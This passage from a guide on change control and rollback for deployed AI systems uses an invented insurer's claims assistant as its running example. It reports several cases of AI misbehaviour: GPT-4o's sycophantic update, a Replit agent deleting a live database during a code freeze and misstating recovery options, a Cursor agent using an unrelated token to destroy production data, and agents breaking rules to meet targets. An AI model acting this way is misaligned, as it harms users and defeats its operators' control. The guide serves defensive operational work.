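Britain has had two similar proposals, both as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel's amendment in the Commons would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. It would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Tim Clement-Jones proposed an emergency power in the Lords in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there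 would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere (full statement in LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks a switch in one country would be largely ineffective without AI companies' cooperation, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). But Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a campaign group that backed Sobel's amendment, says a switch would help if someone used data centres in Britain to launch cyberattacks. A national switch could stop those machines, though not a copy of the same model abroad.

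By late November, the British bill had a milder clause on AI agents. It would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and that companies would still have no duty to report near misses like the one at HelmGuard.

California is at an earlier stage. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the creation of an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems. In early November, The Indian Express reported that the panel had yet to study how such a switch might work.

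## Change control for models, prompts and data

Change control means that no change reaches production (the live system) without a record, a test, an approval and a way to undo it. An administrator who has just pressed a kill switch can then look up what changed before the trouble started.

### What counts as a change

A change, whoever makes it, is anything that could alter how the system answers or acts on the same request. Random variation between replies doesn't count, because the chance of each possible reply stays the same. Much of what determines the claims assistant's behaviour is not code, although software teams tend to think of a change as new code.

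Even a slightly reworded system prompt is a change. In April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the sentences four days after releasing them.

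A refreshed retrieval index is harder to classify. The insurer adds new policies to its index every night, and staff would not keep following a rule that required a manager's approval each time. The insurer can instead approve the refresh procedure once, with automatic checks on the number of documents and the answers to sample questions. A new wording of the water-damage clause falls outside that procedure and needs its own record and test. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly calls for a fixed set of tests after any major update to the documents or any change of model, prompt template or search ranking.

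A new tool permission may change what the assistant does without changing its replies. If the insurer raises the payment limit from £500 to £1,000, the assistant could use the same words as before, but it would now pay a £700 claim that used to go to a human handler.

If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, that also counts as a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that traditional change control misses such an update because it happens outside the company. The insurer can't approve the update in advance, so it has to detect it and then test the system.

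### One update from request to approval

Suppose the insurer opens this record on 21 April 2027 to replace its main model before the supplier retires it. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace the main model with the supplier's next version |
| Reason | The present version retires on 30 June |
| Risk class | High, because the model can request payments |
| Pinned versions | Both models by dated name; system prompt 14; classifier 7c1e90b; payment connector build 212; one snapshot of the policies |
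| Tests | 430 past claims, three runs each; fresh claims; all stored red-team findings |
| Approver | Head of claims, who did not work on the change |
| Way back | Return to the old version, possible until 30 June |

A change's risk class depends on its worst plausible result, not on the size of the edit. At the insurer, any change that could affect payments, access to customers' data or promises of cover is high risk, while a new greeting is low risk.

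A pinned version is an exact version that the deployer names, so the supplier does not replace it by default. Many suppliers also offer a general name that always points to their newest model. This is convenient for experiments, but it would let the supplier decide when the insurer's model is updated. The insurer should also explicitly set options such as the model's reasoning effort. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

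A new model often needs a new prompt, but changing both at once makes a failure hard to trace. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates this combined change as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. An insurer, for example, would first run the new model with the old prompt. Rewriting prompts can take a while. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure.

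The insurer then runs a regression test, which puts a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions to find what has become worse. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend grouping the cases by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group, because a good overall score can hide a serious failure. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may break a security rule. They admit that they chose these thresholds by intuition. The insurer's pass marks could allow a few misread invoices but no disclosure of another customer's policy.

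*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

For the insurer, the possible outcomes are paying the claim, declining it or passing it to a handler. Suppose the outcome changes on 21 of the 430 claims, so D is 4.9%. The old version was right and the new one wrong on 17 of these, and the reverse is true of the other four. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. D alone would not show that the new version was worse, because it also counts improvements. It also misses changed answers that leave the outcome the same.

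The developers find that most of the 17 involve slow leaks, and they clarify the system prompt. In the next run, five claims get worse and six get better. But they wrote the new prompt while looking at these claims, so the insurer also needs claims they haven't seen. *RADE* recommends testing every update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set.

The testers then run every stored attack 20 times, including the doctored plumber's invoice. Even if none succeeds, the new version may still have weaknesses of its own. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), only 1.4% to 7.9% of successful attacks on one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another. The red team therefore spends a few days devising attacks on the new version before the head of claims decides. The head of claims should see individual failures as well as averages.

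### How many test cases an update needs

Suppose the old version handles 95% of claims correctly, and the insurer wants to detect whether the new one handles only 92%. At 400 claims a day, that drop would mean 12 more mistakes.

The size of the test depends on two choices. A 5% significance level means that if the versions are equally good, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the fall is real, the test detects it 80% of the time. If each version gets its own sample of claims, the number of cases per version is

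n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

Detecting a smaller fall takes far more cases because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,100 cases per version to detect.

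Running both versions on the same claims can reduce the number. Some claims are easy and some are hard for any version, and using the same claims removes that source of variation. Let b be the share of claims that only the old version gets right and c the share that only the new version gets right. Then the insurer needs about

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

All four rows of the table describe the same fall from 95% to 92%.

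| Only the old version is right (b) | Only the new version is right (c) | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 254 |
| 4% | 1% | 428 |
| 5% | 2% | 602 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 1,055 |

In the last row, the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, so testing both on the same claims saves nothing. The insurer doesn't know b and c beforehand, but it can estimate them from earlier updates. Its 430 claims are enough for the case in the second row.

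Running each test item only once adds noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran two versions of Llama ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions and compared the results with those from a single run. The single run missed 42% of the questions on which the model had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise. Three runs per question would give fairly reliable results.

### Shadow running, canary release and gates

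In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests, but nobody acts on its output. The old version still answers the customer, and the new version's payment tool records payment requests without paying them. The insurer gets realistic tests without risk to payments, though it pays to run two models and sends customers' data through both. Shadow running is less informative in long conversations. After the first reply, the customer is responding to the old version, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the new one.

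In a canary release, a small share of real traffic goes to the new version before the rest does. The insurer should assign this traffic by customer, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a claim. A release gate is a condition that the new version must meet before it gets more traffic. The insurer should write down the gates before the results arrive.

| Stage | Dates | Real requests answered | Gate |
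|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and repairs | 21 April–19 May | None | No loss on old or fresh claims; no disclosure of other customers' data; approval |
| Shadow running | 19–26 May | None | A handler has reviewed every claim with a different outcome |
| Canary | 26 May–9 June | 5% | Wrong payments, complaints and handovers no more frequent than before |
| Wider release | 9–16 June | 25%, then 50% | The same |
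| Full release and watch period | 16–30 June | 100% | The same; the insurer then closes the record |

During the watch period, the people who made the change stay on call and nobody makes other changes to the assistant. The watch period has to end by 30 June, because the insurer can't return to the old version after that.

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, so the canary gets 500, and the new version has a fault that affects one request in 1,000. The chance that the fault occurs at least once on the first day is

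1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Within a week, or 3,500 requests, it rises to 97%. But if staff or customers recognise only half the cases, the chances fall to 22% and 83%.

Rare types of request take longer to test. Only 20 of the insurer's 400 daily claims go through the canary. A fault that affects one claim in 100 has an 18% chance of appearing on the first day, 76% within a week and 94% within two, so the insurer runs the canary for two weeks.

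### How much changes between versions

A model update can improve the average score and still break many cases that used to work. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, but it became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law, which might matter to a company that wants a model to interpret policies. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, because chance alone could have produced the number of questions on which it got worse.

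Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The old models solved between 121 and 296 problems in one programming set, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those.

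Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips and send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repaired some answers and lost some that only the new version got right. Only one of the three combinations of update and test they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Their method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of hosted models don't provide.

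Both studies used open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, but larger models can also get worse in ways that matter to a deployer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested successive versions on the same 40 invented scenarios, in which an agent could meet a performance target by breaking a rule. The rate of misconduct fell in five of nine model families and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20. The other two increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

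Other models judged the conduct, without human checks, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) ran fixed adversarial prompts on eight model releases and similarly found that safety could improve or worsen between versions. A newer version therefore needs to be tested for safety again, even if the supplier calls it an improvement.

### Updates the supplier does not announce

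Pinning a version prevents the supplier's planned replacements, but the deployer usually cannot verify what runs under that name. Chishti and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same database task on two consecutive days. Its code passed every test on the first day but failed a test for safe encoding on the second. They suspect an unannounced change, although the difference could also be random.

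Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where suppliers offer models, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the suppliers they asked declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

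The probabilities can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and most endpoints don't return them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues present a method that needs only the reply. They search for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them stop appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one, and customers who missed the notice would have seen the same name as before.

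The insurer could run a probe like this cheaply every hour and repeat the full regression test whenever the probe detects a change. It should also run a small sample of claims every day, because a probe of the first word can miss changes later in a reply. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that, after a quiet update, occasionally stops putting non-stop flights first. No error appears, and the problem may continue for weeks before anyone recognises the pattern.

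*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter response, in which the company suspends an agent as soon as the supplier releases a new model version and restores it only after new tests. It allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. At 100 hours a day, two weeks without the assistant would add 1,400 hours to the handlers' work. If the supplier still offers the pinned version, the insurer can avoid this by running the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier has already swapped the model, switching off only the payment tool would remove most of the financial risk during the tests.

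### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A model's answers can also get worse when its supplier hasn't meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults at the company that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would allow much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A customer who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message, so some people got far more bad answers than others. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded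 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had released the fix on all platforms by 18 September.

On 25 August, a faulty configuration on some servers began giving high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the configuration.

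The remaining fault dates from 26 August 2025, when Anthropic replaced a workaround with what it believed was a proper fix. It had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for each model and switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

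Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and canary releases throughout. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy to tell a small decline from normal variation. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to a routine change to the servers.

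The insurer's own tests would have had the same problem. When 0.8% of requests were going to a wrong server, only three or four of its 430 claims would have reached one in a single run. Only in a run near the worst hour, when the rate was 16%, would about 69 have done so. If a fifth of those had gone wrong, the insurer would have seen about 14 new errors.

Customers learned the details five weeks after the routing error began, when a 9 September notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, gave dates for two of the faults. The notice described the routing error as resolved, although the fix was still reaching some platforms.

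Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company relied too much on evaluations and noted an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Such tests might have caught some of the errors, but they could easily have missed the compiler bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on what the machine had just done.

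### The 2026 postmortem

Anthropic published a comparable account in April 2026. Besides the new length limits and the lower default effort, it describes a caching bug in Claude Code. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

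Companies that called the models directly were unaffected, because all three problems were in Anthropic's own products. An insurer that had bought Claude Code would have had no say in any of the changes. Many of Anthropic's staff were using a different build from the public one, and unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. The company now wants more of its staff to use the public build. It also plans to test every system prompt change on each model and to phase in changes more gradually if they could reduce quality.

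Users can gather useful evidence themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account largely matches the symptoms she reported, though it doesn't confirm all her findings. The insurer could make the same comparison from its own log.

### Emergency changes and the cost of delay

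Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the insurer's text extractor that lets an uploaded invoice run code on the server. The insurer can't spend ten weeks on the repair. An emergency change reaches production after a shorter check, and the rest of the process follows afterwards:

1. The duty analyst turns off uploads, which removes the immediate danger and gives everyone more time.
2. An engineer and one approver agree on the repair and record the time and reason.
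3. The engineer runs a short test, perhaps 50 genuine invoices and the most serious stored attacks.
4. The repaired extractor goes live, and the analyst turns uploads back on and watches the results.
5. Within two working days, the team completes the full tests and a second person reviews the change.

If nobody completes the last step, a manager should get an alert. The software shouldn't remove the repair automatically, because that would reopen the flaw. The insurer should also count its emergency changes. If half of all changes are emergencies, people are probably using the shorter route to avoid tests.

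Critics of change control object, often rightly, that slow approval leaves known holes open. Suppose a flaw costs the insurer £2,000 a day, and releasing the repair on the same day has a 5% chance of causing £40,000 of damage. Waiting a week for approval would cost £14,000, compared with an expected cost of £2,000 for releasing the repair that day.

The usual advice is to scale controls with risk, which depends on people judging the risk correctly in advance. A higher payment limit, unlike a new greeting, would need approval from the head of claims, and an urgent repair would go through a shorter approval process. Risk can be hard to judge when a change looks minor. Anthropic's server change of August 2025 was routine, and the company's length limits were only two sentences long.

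The insurer can reduce this problem by running the automatic tests and a canary for every change, including those that look harmless, since both take little staff time. Approvals, new red-team attacks and long watch periods can then depend on the change's risk class.

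## Rolling back an update

According to the change record for its new model, the insurer can return to the old version until 30 June. This would be a rollback, the return of a system to an earlier version that the company knows works. A rollback changes what the system does next but does not undo what it has already done.

Suppose a new version of the claims assistant starts paying for damage that the policies exclude. Turning off the payment tool would stop all payments, including correct ones. Patching forward means fixing the fault and releasing a newer version. This keeps the benefits of the update but puts another change into production while everyone is in a hurry. Restoring a backup brings back lost or overwritten data but discards whatever people entered after the backup was made. A compensating action, such as asking a customer to return a payment, offsets something that has already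 happened.

The insurer may need several of these after one bad update. Rollback is usually the best way to restore service when nobody knows the cause yet. If the cause is obvious and the fix is small, releasing the fix may be quicker.

### Preparing for a rollback

Most of the work comes before the release.

| Requirement | At the insurer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier bundle | The old model's name, system prompt, index snapshot, tool definitions and guardrail settings, saved together | The old model runs with the new prompt, a combination nobody has tested |
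| Compatible data | The new version adds fields to claim records and leaves the existing ones alone | The old version can't read this week's claims |
| Spare capacity | The old classifier's servers stay available until the watch period ends | The old version fails under the full load |
| Written triggers | Five wrong payments in a daily sample of 50 | People argue about whether the figures are bad enough |
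| A named decider | The duty manager, with a deputy | Nobody wants to reverse a colleague's launch |
| A rehearsal | The test copy moves to the new version and back | The first attempt takes place during an incident |

If 2% of payments are normally wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain five or more wrong ones on about one day in 300, so the trigger rarely goes off by chance.

Data formats are easy to overlook. The database company Neon warns that reverting an application's code without its database can leave broken queries and mismatched data, and suggests saving a database snapshot with every version. This suits an application still in development, but an insurer that restored Tuesday's database on Friday would lose three days of claims. The insurer is better off keeping the old database fields until it no longer needs the old version.

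### A rollback in order

A rollback of the claims assistant would take six steps:

1. If the harm can't wait, the duty analyst stops it, for example by turning off the payment tool.
2. An engineer saves the logs and blocks all other changes, including any automatic release that would reinstall the new version overnight.
3. The engineer runs the failing cases on the old bundle. If they fail there too, the update probably isn't the cause and a rollback won't help.
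4. The engineer confirms that the supplier still offers the old model and that no part of the old bundle has a known security hole.
5. The duty manager approves the rollback. The software sends 5% of customers to the old bundle, then the rest, or everyone at once if the harm is severe.
6. The software clears stored answers and passes conversations that the new version has affected to a person.

Step 6 matters because the model receives the earlier messages again at every turn. If the new version has promised a customer that her fence is covered, the old version will have that promise in its input and may repeat it.

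The insurer then checks the log for requests that still carry the new version's number, since a forgotten server may be running that version. The insurer also reruns the failing cases and the stored red-team attacks. Complaints, handovers and wrong payments should return to their previous levels within a day or so. If they don't, something besides the update is wrong.

### What a rollback leaves behind

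Some effects of an update disappear when someone changes a setting, and others are permanent.

| Affected item | Way to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Routing of customers | Change the setting | Nothing |
| Prompt and configuration | Restore the saved files | Replies already sent |
| Retrieval index | Switch to the old snapshot | A gap where newer policies should be |
| Hosted model | Call the old version by name | The new model, if the supplier has retired the old one |
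| Overwritten records | Restore them from a log or backup | Conflicts with later entries |
| Payments | Ask for the money back | Whatever the recipients keep |
| Messages | Send a correction | Anything customers did after reading the original |
| Disclosed personal data | None | The recipient's knowledge of it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring something exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever restores it must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

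If the assistant changes a customer's address in the insurer's own database, the insurer can meet all three conditions as long as the log has the old address and no letter has gone to the new one. A payment doesn't meet them, because the insurer needs the recipient's help to get the money back. An email no longer meets them once the customer has read it.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of a failed update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

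Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored examples, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

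The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

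The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please users had a good chance of passing them.

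Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, says the biggest mistake was OpenAI's decision to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good. The insurer could similarly let any claims handler who finds the new version's replies odd delay the release until someone has investigated.

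The reversal went fairly well. OpenAI still had the previous version, and the prompt change limited the harm during the slower full rollback. But OpenAI finished that rollback about four days after the rollout, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its own account, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback also could not retract advice that ChatGPT had already given. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) says one Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

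### Undoing an agent's actions

An agent may change dozens of records before anyone notices a fault, and restoring its earlier software does not undo those changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, the text it has accumulated, from its effects on the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it found, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

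Developers have three main tools for rolling back an update. A transaction log lists every action in order, with the values before and after it. A snapshot is a copy of files or a database at one moment. Compensating actions offset changes that neither a log nor a snapshot can undo.

Suppose the insurer's agent changes a customer's address, books a plumber and emails her a confirmation, all on the wrong claim. To undo this, the software works backwards through the log, emailing a correction, cancelling the plumber and restoring the address. The reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method to the saga, a database technique that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. SagaLLM, a research system, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent with a list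 of the actions taken.

Restoring a snapshot can erase good changes along with bad ones. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate edit and restored the snapshot. This returned the file to its original state but also erased the legitimate edit. A procedure that merged the versions kept edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools outside the mildest class, 115 got the most severe label, which covers any tool that discloses information to outsiders. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, and 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were more severe.

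#### Repeated payments after a restore

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a £380 claim and crashes before recording it. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent requests the payment again. Banks can catch such repeats by checking the unique reference on each request. But if the model generates the reference, it will probably produce a different one the second time, and the bank will treat the request as a new payment.

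In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore ended in a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten trials without a restore. In two further trials, a restored agent reused an approval meant for a single action, because the approval service kept no record of used approvals. When the service did keep a record, it rejected the reuse. A dishonest payee could deliberately cause the crash, and an employee could misuse the rewind feature to revive an old approval.

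Zheng and colleagues propose a tool that logs irreversible actions and compares them with what the agent requests after a restore, but they had not yet evaluated it. A simpler remedy is for the insurer's payment tool to build the reference from the claim and invoice numbers, and keep the list of paid invoices where restoring the agent won't affect it.

#### Deleted databases and undo products

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). When Lemkin asked, the agent said a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent's answer about whether data can be recovered is predicted text, like its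 other answers, so a person should always try the restore.

Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and its *Production databases* documentation now states that the agent can't modify a live database. But Replit tells users that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that restoring a live database is a separate procedure.

A similar deletion on 24 April 2026 hit PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a credential while working in a test environment. The agent found another access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

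The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database.

Railway later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. This difference was already known. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

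Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour window now covers the interface too. That would have helped PocketOS, but a deletion on a Friday evening still becomes final on Sunday evening, before many offices reopen. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's applications, typically keeps seven days of history, so a fault discovered after ten days can't be undone by rewinding the database.

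None of these products can recall an email or a bank transfer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several newer research systems for agent recovery and finds that all of them still depend on the outside provider once an action has reached a system outside the company.

### When the earlier version is the less safe one

The earlier version is often safer because the company has seen it work for months. But an update may have fixed one fault while introducing another, and a rollback brings the old fault back. When Anthropic returned Claude Code's default reasoning effort to "high" in April 2026, it restored a setting that had sometimes made the program appear frozen.

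It can be hard to choose between an update and the version it replaced, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna shows. OpenAI updated the model on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A rollback would presumably reduce the errors but bring back some of the flattery, so a company has to decide which fault does more harm to its customers.

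The assumption is most dangerous when the update fixed a security flaw. Suppose the insurer's emergency repair of its text extractor replaced version 4.2.0 with 4.2.1. Rolling back to the earlier bundle would let uploaded invoices run code on the server again, and by then attackers may have read about the flaw.

Attackers may also try to force a return to the older version, which is called a downgrade attack. An attacker could send the new version inputs that make it crash, hoping that an automatic trigger will restore the old one. If a server still accepts requests for old versions by name, the attacker may only need to request one. Signatures don't prevent this, because the publisher's signature on version 4.2.0 remains valid after the flaw becomes known.

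A version floor is the lowest version of a component that the system will run. Once the insurer sets the floor for its text extractor at 4.2.1, its servers refuse 4.2.0 even if an administrator selects it. The release software's login must not have permission to lower the floor, since anyone who stole that login could then lower the floor and install an older version. Exceptions should require approval from two people and expire automatically.

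The insurer raises the minimum allowed version only when a release fixes a security hole, and only for the affected component, because raising it with every release would make rollback impossible. On the same day, it puts the fixed component into the saved earlier bundle and tests the result. It can then restore the old model and prompt without restoring the old extractor.

Rolling back a model also removes any security improvements built into it. An insurer that went back from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would lose much of the newer model's resistance to prompt injection. It could turn off the payment tool or lower the tool's limit until a repaired update was ready.

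### A failed update of the claims assistant

The insurer released its new model to all customers on 16 June 2027. That night, a storm blew down hundreds of garden fences, which the insurer's policies exclude. None of the 280 claims in the two-week canary release had involved a fence. The new model classed the fence claims as storm damage, and the payment tool approved them because it checked only whether the policy covered storm damage.

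| Friday 18 June | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Handlers find 9 wrong payments in a sample of 50 from Thursday, all for fences. The trigger is five. |
| 10:05 | The duty analyst turns off the payment tool. Customers can still report claims. |
| 10:20 | An engineer runs 20 fence claims on both versions. The new one requests payment for 13 and the old one for none. |
| 10:30 | The engineer checks the old bundle against the version floors. It passes because the insurer added text extractor 4.2.1 to it on 2 June. |
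| 10:35 | The duty manager approves the rollback, and 5% of customers move to the old version. |
| 11:05 | The engineer finds no new errors and moves everyone else. |
| 11:45 | The log shows only the old version, the short tests pass, and the analyst turns payments back on. |

Without the floor, the insurer could have fixed the fence payments by reinstalling an extractor that let strangers run code on its server.

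The log records the version behind each request, so the insurer can list what the new model did. The model made 62 payments for fences, averaging £310 and totalling £19,220. The insurer writes them off because the mistake was its own. Another 23 customers have a written promise of cover but no payment yet. The insurer takes legal advice on whether it must honour the promises, and then a handler phones each customer. Air Canada had to pay when its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy.

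The old model retires in 12 days, so the insurer still has to repair the new one. Developers add the list of excluded items to the payment tool's check, clarify the system prompt and test both changes on past storm claims. There isn't time for another two-week canary. A one-week canary at 5% would cover only about 140 claims, so the insurer keeps the new version's payment tool off until handlers have reviewed a larger sample of its decisions. If they haven't finished by 30 June, the assistant will keep answering customers and the handlers will make the payments.

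## What laws and standards require of deployers

If the insurer operates only in Britain, no AI-specific law obliged it to red-team the claims assistant, keep the old version or rehearse the rollback. Governments and industry bodies elsewhere have published a good deal about these controls, in documents with very different force:

- Binding law, such as the EU AI Act, lets an authority fine a company that breaks it.
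- Supervisory guidance tells companies and inspectors what a regulator will look at. Companies can usually depart from it if they have a good reason.
- A certifiable standard is a private document. A company pays an outside auditor to confirm that it meets the standard, often because customers want to see the certificate.
- A voluntary framework is a set of suggestions that nobody enforces unless a contract or a regulator refers to it.

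### The EU AI Act

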